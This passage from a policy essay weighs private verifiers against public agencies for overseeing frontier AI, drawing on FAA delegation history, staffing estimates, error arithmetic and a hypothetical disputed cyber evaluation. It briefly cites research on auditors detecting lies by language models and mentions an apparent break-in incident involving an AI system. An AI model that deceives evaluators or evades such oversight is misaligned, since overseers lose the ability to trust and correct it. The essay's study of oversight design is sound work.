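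Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to undergo safety reviews. The accord could prolong that delay if officials share David Sacks's reported view that it completed the job. Microsoft's call for compulsory government testing two months later is evidence against that effect. Disagreement in Congress and lobbying could also explain the delay, so the evidence that voluntary promises caused it is only suggestive.

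*Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses a mathematical model to study how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another. In the model, self-regulation saves government some administrative costs but also leads to delays. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a slow-moving problem, but it is less so when a dangerous ability can spread within a year, as Dean Ball expects of AI.

### Leicht's fear of atrophy

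Anton Leicht argues in The Dispatch that turning to licensed private regulators out of frustration with government's present weakness would "further atrophy state capacity", because governments would have less and less reason to understand AI in detail or stay in touch with experts. Lawmakers could grow complacent and lose track of what the most advanced models can do.

He describes a loss of incentive to learn, rather than a loss of staff. An official who has to decide whether a model is safe must learn how to judge it. If a private regulator decides instead, the official doesn't need that knowledge until something goes wrong. By then it may be too late to learn, and the legislature may not know which experts to consult.

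Some supporters of private governance would welcome a smaller public role. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* describes a network of private institutes under federal supervision. It suggests that, with enough experience, governance could become "more and more private" and better protected from politicians who regulate imaginary risks. Under that plan, government would deliberately step back at the stage when Leicht expects it to need more knowledge.

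No licensed private regulator oversees frontier AI yet, so his claim is a prediction that can currently be tested only against experience in other fields.

### When governments contract out

Governments have long paid private companies to do public work. Communications of the ACM's *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential* reports that the US federal government spends twice as much on contractors as on its own employees. The article argues that outsourcing increases the need for skilled officials, since someone in government has to manage the projects.

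Resh (2025), who studies government capacity, told a congressional hearing that the civil service had not grown to match decades of expansion in contracting and regulatory oversight. If a government delegates to avoid hiring, its remaining officials have more to supervise and less time to learn about each thing they oversee.

Delegation may also affect whether those officials want to stay. Lee, Fernandez and Lee (2020), in *An Overlooked Cost of Contracting Out*, studied this among federal employees whose own jobs had not moved to contractors, while earlier research had mostly followed people whose jobs had. But employees who intend to leave may not do so, and those who stay can also lose technical skills.

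Studies that tracked an agency's abilities over many years would provide stronger evidence. Joaquin and Greitens (2012), in *Contract Management Capacity Breakdown?*, observed that many studies examine the decision to contract out but few track whether governments remain able to manage the contracts. They looked for changes in this ability in American local governments between 1997 and 2007. Even a clear decline would be imperfect evidence about AI, because managing a contract for a local service takes different skills from judging a model's safeguards.

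Governments also lose experts for reasons unrelated to private oversight. Leicht's own essay mentions the Trump administration's drive to cut what it considered bloat. Any study of private AI regulators would have to separate their effect on government expertise from that of budget cuts like these.

### What happened to the FAA's engineers

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, is the closest parallel to what Leicht fears. Government investigators examined its technical staff several times, before and after the 737 MAX crashes.

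An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2011) found that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for the wider enforcement duties that came with delegating certification work to companies. One engineer missed that a manufacturer's plan did not show compliance with rules on flight controls. The software meant to direct engineers to risky projects relied on the engineers' own subjective judgments, and they complained that it tended to rate projects as low risk whatever they entered.

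A joint government and industry report nevertheless recommended more delegation in 2012. By 2015, about 80 organizations were approving work on behalf of the FAA, according to an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015). AIN's *DOT IG Finds FAA Oversight Lacking* (2015) reported that the audit again found problems with staffing and with how the FAA chose what to examine.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the aircraft's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that staff shortages in the FAA's Boeing office may have left too few specialists involved. Some of the office's engineers had limited experience with key technical features of the aircraft. The agency also knew too little about the flight-control software to independently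 assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

The shortages continued. A 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office still struggled to balance their own certification work with supervising Boeing's. In March 2026, the department's deputy inspector general testified that a shortage of FAA inspectors made it hard to "retain institutional knowledge" (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026).

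These findings clearly show that an agency can delegate work without keeping enough skilled people to supervise it. They show much less clearly that delegation caused the shortage, since the agency may have delegated because it already had too few engineers. The international panel seems to have had this possibility in mind when it recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that a shortage would never limit its choice to keep work for itself. Delegation and the shortage could also reinforce each other, because an agency that delegates for lack of engineers gives the ones it has fewer chances to learn.

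Other shortages had little to do with the private scheme. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that many of the FAA's safety staff could soon retire. The panel found that the FAA had very few experts on how pilots interact with automated systems, and it may never have had enough of them.

Most aviation authorities delegate, partly to gain access to more experts, and the panel did not think delegation was the basic mistake. It wrote that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" if the agency stays adequately involved. The FAA's experience therefore supports Leicht's recommendation that public capacity should grow alongside private oversight more than it supports his prediction that private oversight will shrink public capacity.

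Aviation also offers some support for Leicht's worry about lawmakers. The Senate Commerce Committee's investigation drew on seven whistleblowers with experience at the FAA, Boeing and General Electric, among others. Information from some of them shaped the aviation safety reforms that Congress passed in December 2020. The expertise existed, but Congress got some of the information it needed from whistleblowers, after the crashes.

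### Do public institutes learn from private evaluators?

For AI, the most useful evidence would show where skilled evaluators work over time. Only a few individual cases are publicly known, such as the Anthropic employee who left for METR. They show that developers and private evaluators hire from the same small group of people, but not that private evaluators are drawing staff away from government.

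A large market for private regulators could start to crowd out public expertise. Google's proposed oversight body, for example, would pay competitive salaries. But developers already pay far more than government can, so many of the people a private regulator hired might never have become officials. Some might join government later, with experience they could not have gained in a small public office. Counting how many experts move into and out of government, before and after a licensing scheme begins, would help settle the question.

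How much public officials learn from private tests depends on what they get to see. They can learn a lot from a detailed public report like METR's on the Hugging Face incident. They will learn less from the annual reports of California's verifiers, which don't have to include any findings, or from the redacted audit reports that Illinois will receive. Laws like these will build knowledge in audit firms while passing little of it to the state.

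Officials who rely on a private result, rather than learn from it, cannot check it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, may be an example of such reliance. But the warning came from a company reporting a problem, not from a private regulator that had replaced a public one, so the episode is only weak evidence that private governance weakens public expertise.

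### Do companies' own rules become the law?

GovAI found that legislators in California, New York and the European Union borrowed from developers' safety frameworks. Whether this favored the industry depends on what the laws would otherwise have required.

California offers a rough comparison. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of major models to adopt measures such as audits and kill switches, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year, the state enacted the milder SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks. By then, developers had been publishing similar frameworks for about two years. The law therefore made an existing practice mandatory and left out much of what companies had resisted.

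The frameworks may have made this weaker law possible by giving legislators something ready-made to require. But companies had lobbied against SB 1047, and the governor might have insisted on a milder bill anyway. Without the frameworks, California might have enacted a stronger law or no law at all.

Illinois's law is evidence that legislators can start with a company's rules and go further. It also relies on developers' own frameworks, but it requires outside audits. The European Union went further still by giving officials the power to withdraw a model. In both places, lawmakers based binding rules partly on company practice, much as states wrote private fire codes into law.

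Private standards can speed up a law while narrowing what it decides. A legislature that copies a private framework's list of dangers saves months of technical work. If it also lets each company decide what level of danger is acceptable, it lets industry settle a question that should be decided in public. Legislators can use the list and still set the acceptable level themselves, but only if someone on their side understands the technical material well enough to recognize which parts involve public choices.

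### Was there public expertise to crowd out?

Supporters of private governance reasonably reply that governments knew little about frontier AI before anyone proposed a private regulator, so private schemes cannot have caused the original gap in expertise and may help to fill it.

Industry built about 60 percent of notable AI models in 2023 and nearly 90 percent in 2024, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. Kim explains that the state had a part in the early internet because private investors held back until they could see whether it would be profitable. It had no such part in AI because machine learning looked profitable from early on, and a few technology companies already had the data and the skilled staff.

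The history of the first voluntary commitments also suggests that private governance doesn't simply erode public expertise. In the same year that companies made those commitments to the White House, Britain created its AI safety institute and the United States set up the office that became CAISI. In these cases, public expertise grew from almost nothing while private governance was expanding. Both may have resulted from public concern about AI, which rose sharply that year.

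But the reply does not fully answer Leicht, who is concerned with what governments will do next. A private scheme could help keep a gap in public capacity open even if it did not create it. Suppose a finance ministry must choose between spending $50 million on a public testing laboratory and relying on a private scheme that appears to cost taxpayers nothing. The private scheme gives the ministry a reason to postpone the laboratory, which would leave public capacity smaller than it would have been, even if no existing expert resigned.

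This kind of loss is hard to observe because it consists of people a government never hired. Researchers could compare the budgets of public testing offices in places that adopt private licensing with those in similar places that do not. California's scheme is too new for that comparison.

### Keeping public staff in practice

A legislature that wants private oversight can make crowding out less likely through the way it designs the scheme.

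The most direct method is to have public staff repeat some of the private tests. In Gujarat, rechecks discouraged pollution auditors from lying. In AI, they would also give officials regular practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that private verifiers carry out 40 major tests a year and the licensing body employs ten specialists. If it repeats 10 percent of the tests, or four a year, each specialist leads one every two and a half years. AI is changing so fast that much of what they learned would be out of date by their next test. If it repeats 25 percent, or ten a year, each specialist leads one every year.

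Rechecks by public staff only help if the staff have the same access as the private verifiers. A law could require verifiers to give the licensing body their full results and test methods, with protection for trade secrets. It could also reserve the most sensitive tests for public staff, which would guarantee them some difficult work.

Secondments would let officials see how private teams operate. A specialist from the licensing body might work at a verifier for six months and then return to train colleagues. The nuclear industry's INPO already borrows inspectors from other plants. But the verifier could use the visit to recruit the specialist, and an official might later go easy on former teammates. The law could require seconded staff to return to the licensing body for a minimum period and bar them from supervising the verifier that hosted them for a year or two.

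Fees could pay for the public staff. To match the $28.0 million that the administration requested for CAISI, six large developers would each pay about $4.7 million a year. The money should go straight to the licensing body, so that public supervision grows with any private scheme. An agency that depends on fees may hesitate to upset the companies that pay them, as audit firms do. Compulsory fees, with amounts fixed by law, would reduce that danger because developers could not punish a strict agency by taking their money elsewhere.

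If private governance reduces the demand for legislation, fees and rechecks would do little to restore it. A legislature could instead make the private scheme's legal benefits expire after, say, three years unless legislators voted to renew them. Before the vote, the licensing body would publish the results of its own tests and list the dangers that the private standards left out. Legislators would then have to revisit the subject even without a disaster.

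## How should private and public oversight be weighed against each other?

A government that wants both private and public overseers has to decide which of them does each task. These tasks range from reading a company's risk procedures to trying to get a model to help design a nerve agent, and the best overseer for one may be a poor choice for another.

### Three steps for dividing the work

Stein and colleagues offer a method based on how nine existing systems divide the work. The systems cover company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, aircraft, medical software, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. In each, someone has to develop the audit, someone has to collect the evidence and someone has to judge it, and these need not be the same body. A government that wants to divide up AI audits, including tests of models, would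 take three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if a failure could badly hurt people outside the company, if the risk is poorly understood, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the auditor has to see sensitive information. A critical audit needs an independent auditor, meaning a public body or specialists appointed by one.
2. Find out who has the staff, skill and access to do the work, or could build them efficiently. Efficiency matters most when there are many audits to do and none is very critical.
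3. Choose the auditor whose strengths fit. Public bodies are usually independent and can get security clearances, but they add staff slowly. Auditors chosen by the company are more flexible, but have a reason to be lenient.

Private laboratories test radio devices, and government supervises the laboratories, because there are too many kinds of device for an agency to test them all and a faulty one does little harm. Aircraft are few and can kill hundreds of people, so the aviation regulator takes part in every stage, at least formally.

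For frontier AI, the three steps lead to this division:

| Work | Who should do it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a developer's risk management, records and emergency plans | Private auditors under public supervision | Other industries have established methods, and the findings would be of little use to an attacker |
| Checking protection against theft | Mostly private auditors under public supervision | The methods are fairly mature, though some findings are sensitive |
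| Running standard tests through ordinary access to the model | Private auditors under public supervision | The tests are cheap and often automated |
| Looking for dangerous abilities with access to the model's inner workings | A public body, or experts it appoints | The results could reveal how to misuse the model, the work is expensive, and the possible harm is large and uncertain |

Deep testing also suits a public body because few companies build frontier models, so even an agency that grows slowly might keep up.

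The division of work between public and private bodies can change over time. In fields including aviation and health care, public bodies with continued access to information learned enough to write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. A government that delegates in-depth testing from the start may never learn what makes a test good.

Writing a test is also a separate task from running it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025) considers four possible sources of tests: government, contractors working with government, outside groups funded by grants, and the AI companies. It applies nine criteria to judge who is capable of developing a test and who is suitable. An AI company, for example, may know its model better than anyone but still have a conflict of interest.

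Stein and colleagues' method cannot settle how dangerous AI is. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as possible harm and the cost of verification. Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scored anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the range. Two people could therefore follow the same steps and reach different answers because one expects catastrophes and the other doesn't. Some of the measures are also crude. For example, they judged how uncertain a risk is partly by the length of the international standards about it.

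### How many public staff?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. One of their calculations applies the ratio of public staff to revenue in other industries to a $25 billion American AI industry. The American aviation regulator had about 1,800 people on comparable work for an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or 29 per billion dollars, which would mean about 720 people for AI. The ratio for medical devices gives about 160, and the ratio for credit ratings, where public staff do much less of the auditing, gives fewer than 30.

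They also asked 11 specialists how much work each kind of audit would take. A review of a developer's management would need one to three people for a few weeks, while a deep test for dangerous abilities could need 10 to 100 people for a month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers each release three major models a year and a public body runs two deep tests on each. That makes

6 × 3 × 2 = 36 tests a year

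which would keep between 30 and 300 people busy full-time.

These estimates date from early 2024, and the industry has since grown so much that scaling by revenue no longer makes sense. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. At the aviation ratio, a $250 billion industry would need about 7,200 public auditors, even if the same few companies still built all the frontier models. Stein and colleagues themselves warn that an industry's size does not necessarily match its need for audits.

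The 2024 estimates also assume a short burst of testing for each model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release comes too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. To catch such a problem, outside staff would have to be at the company all year, which would probably take more people than occasional tests.

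Some audits may need less access than people assume. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small AI programs to act as auditors. They varied the size of the programs, how much of a model each program could see and how many questions it could ask. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and larger auditing programs helped more than seeing the model's inner workings. For detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, access to one layer of the model's internal calculations gave most of the benefit.

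Two of the three experiments used small, simple models, so the exact tradeoffs may not hold for frontier AI. But the results suggest asking what each test requires before assigning it to a public body. A private auditor with a large computing budget could do some of the testing from outside, while checking for deception by the developer would still require someone with deep access.

Even the lower estimates are ambitious for the United States. If each public employee cost $250,000 a year, including equipment, 300 people would cost $75 million, almost seven times CAISI's budget.

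### Which mistake costs more?

Stein and colleagues leave enforcement out of their analysis, so their method does not settle who should decide whether to release a model when the evidence is unclear. To answer that question, it helps to compare the consequences of approving a dangerous model with those of holding back a safe one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying a model for a month costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, of which the developer loses $1 billion. If the model is dangerous, releasing it now causes $100 billion in damage that a month of preparation would have prevented. The delay is worthwhile for society if the chance of danger is above

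$2 billion / $100 billion = 2%

The developer expects lawsuits and lost customers to make it pay only $5 billion of the damage, so it prefers to wait only if the chance is above

$1 billion / $5 billion = 20%

If everyone agrees that the risk is 10 percent, the public should want a delay and the developer should want to release. Better testing would not resolve this disagreement, because both already agree on the risk.

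A private verifier that wants the developer's business has an incentive to move toward the developer's 20 percent. *Outsider Oversight* recommends letting a regulator choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Either would weaken that incentive, but auditors could still share the industry's views or hope to work there later.

Public officials face a different pressure, because voters may blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice the benefits lost when a model arrives late. Officials might therefore delay a model when the risk is as low as 0.5 percent. If they delayed all 18 models in the earlier example by a month, society would lose $36 billion a year. An agency captured by industry could instead accept too much risk, and one under political direction might apply a 20 percent threshold to a friendly company and a 0.5 percent threshold to a critic. Deadlines,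 published reasons and court review would limit these problems, though secret evidence weakens all three.

A mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. The agency can lift the delay when new evidence arrives, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of a model. That is a good reason to make short delays easy to impose and long ones hard.

### Dividing power

Brundage and colleagues argue on political grounds for leaving most audits to private bodies. Government will have broad powers over AI anyway, through regulation and national security policy. If it also did most of the testing, one institution would produce the evidence, judge it and act on it. A government that wanted to punish a company could then choose tests that would help justify doing so. Private auditors with other employers and incentives would make that harder, because officials who ignored their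 findings would have to explain why.

This protection works only if officials need the findings before they can act. The Commerce Department did not need any in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. A legislature could require an independent technical finding before a long restriction, while allowing brief emergency restrictions without one.

Brundage and colleagues also want to protect the body that supervises auditors from capture by any one government or by industry. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, and giving significant representation to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Large countries may not accept foreign appointees on a body that handles sensitive security information, though.

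Dividing the work also has a drawback, since each body can blame another when something goes wrong. A law can reduce this problem by naming who makes each decision.

### What independent public testers add

Public testers can be worth having even if they are worse than private ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that private auditors miss 30 percent of serious faults and public testers miss 40 percent. If their errors are independent, meaning that a fault missed by one is no more likely to escape the other, the share that both miss is

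0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

or 12 percent. The weaker testers have cut the number of missed faults by more than half. If the public body only reads the private report, 30 percent are still missed. An expert reader might notice that the auditors used a weak method, but would still need to test the model to find the faults.

Real errors are rarely fully independent. Suppose that 20 of every 100 serious faults are of a kind neither side can detect, perhaps because both use the same published tests. To keep the same overall error rates, private auditors miss 10 of the other 80 faults and public testers miss 20 of them. If those errors are independent, both sides miss

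20 + 80 × (10/80) × (20/80) = 22.5 faults

so the public tests reduce the missed faults by only a quarter. Public testers should therefore write some of their own tests and keep them secret from private auditors as well as developers.

The case for making one tester public depends partly on whether private evaluators are independent of one another. Two private auditors that each miss 30 percent of problems would together miss only 9 percent if their errors were independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that the same names recur across the twelve member organizations of the AI Evaluator Forum, and that many belong to a network that grew on donations from the effective altruism movement. Shared donors and board members do not prove that evaluators make the same technical mistakes, but people in the same circles may worry about the same dangers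 and overlook others.

In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to admit several organizations and let them report how their conclusions differ. That would help reveal one organization's mistakes, but not mistakes that all of them make. A public laboratory would have a different source of funding, though it would probably hire from the same small field.

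More testers also raise more false alarms. If private and public testers each wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models, and do so independently, at least one of them will flag

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

or 19 percent. A single alarm should therefore lead to a further check before anyone imposes a long delay.

### A disputed test

Suppose outside evaluators test a new model ten days before its planned release. With the model's help, people with little training break into 30 of 50 simulated company networks, up from 6 with the previous model. The developer replies that the simulated networks lacked ordinary defenses and that the released version will refuse such requests, and the evaluators and the developer could both be sincere.

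Rosenbacke and colleagues define a system as under control when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and can be held accountable if they fail to. The table applies similar questions to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the result? | Who can verify it? | Who can delay the release? | Who answers for the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
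| Voluntary commitments | The developer and its evaluators, and others if the contract allows | Anyone the developer admits | The developer | The developer's executives, to their board and perhaps later in court |
| Optional IVOs | The developer and any IVO it hired | That IVO | The developer | The developer's executives, with the audit as possible evidence in court |
| Compulsory licensed verifiers | The developer, the verifier and the licensing body | The verifier, and a second team if the licensing body orders one | The verifier or licensing body, if release requires their approval | The verifier, to the licensing body, which answers to the legislature |
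| Public agency | The developer and the agency, and the public if the agency publishes | The agency's staff | The agency, if the law gives it that power | The agency's head, to legislators and the courts |

If developers have made only voluntary commitments, the evaluators' contract determines whether anyone else learns about the 30 networks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A full description of the attacks could also help criminals. But a developer could use the same contract terms to suppress the evaluators' conclusion along with the dangerous details.

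Checking the result would mean repeating the attacks with ordinary defenses in place, and the developer decides who gets the time and access to do that. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

Access has since improved somewhat. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but says they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. In the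 example, the evaluators could object to the release but not delay it.

Optional IVOs change little unless the developer hires one. Even then, the state may not learn what the IVO found, because California's law, as published on GovBuddy, does not require an IVO's annual report to include its findings. A written warning from the IVO might still persuade the developer to delay releasing the model. If criminals later used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could try to use the warning in court. That risk gives a developer that expects a bad result a reason not to hire an IVO.

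A developer cannot avoid testing under compulsory licensing, but it may still be able to ignore the result. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. Requiring an audit does not by itself let anyone delay a release. To stop developers from ignoring the results, a law would have to make approval a condition of release.

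The verifier would then have to choose between approving a model it considers dangerous and angering a client. The law could bar the developer from switching verifiers during the dispute. The licensing body could also have a second team repeat the test with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a check on audit quality. If successful break-ins fell from 30 to 7 when the second team added ordinary defenses, the developer's objection would look sound.

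A public agency could combine the test with classified intelligence about hackers' plans, and warn hospitals and power companies before the release. It would still need legal power to order a delay. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Without its own specialists, the agency would have to trust either the evaluators or the developer. It might also keep the model off the market for political reasons and cite secret evidence.

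A system that combines private and public oversight could pause releases automatically. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices cross a preset level. An AI law could set a threshold for cyber tests and pause any release for 14 days if a licensed verifier found that a model exceeded it. Public testers would repeat the test, and a named official would then clear the model or extend the pause, with published reasons and a right of appeal. If nobody signed a decision in time, the pause would end. That deadline would protect the developer from a slow agency, but it would also allow a dangerous model to be released if the agency lacked the staff to decide in time.

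At the costs assumed earlier, a two-week pause would cost society about $1 billion. It would be worth imposing if there were more than a 1 percent chance that it would prevent $100 billion in damage. But if a deep test takes 10 to 100 people one month, finishing it in two weeks would take roughly 20 to 200 people, and the government would have to employ them before the dispute began.
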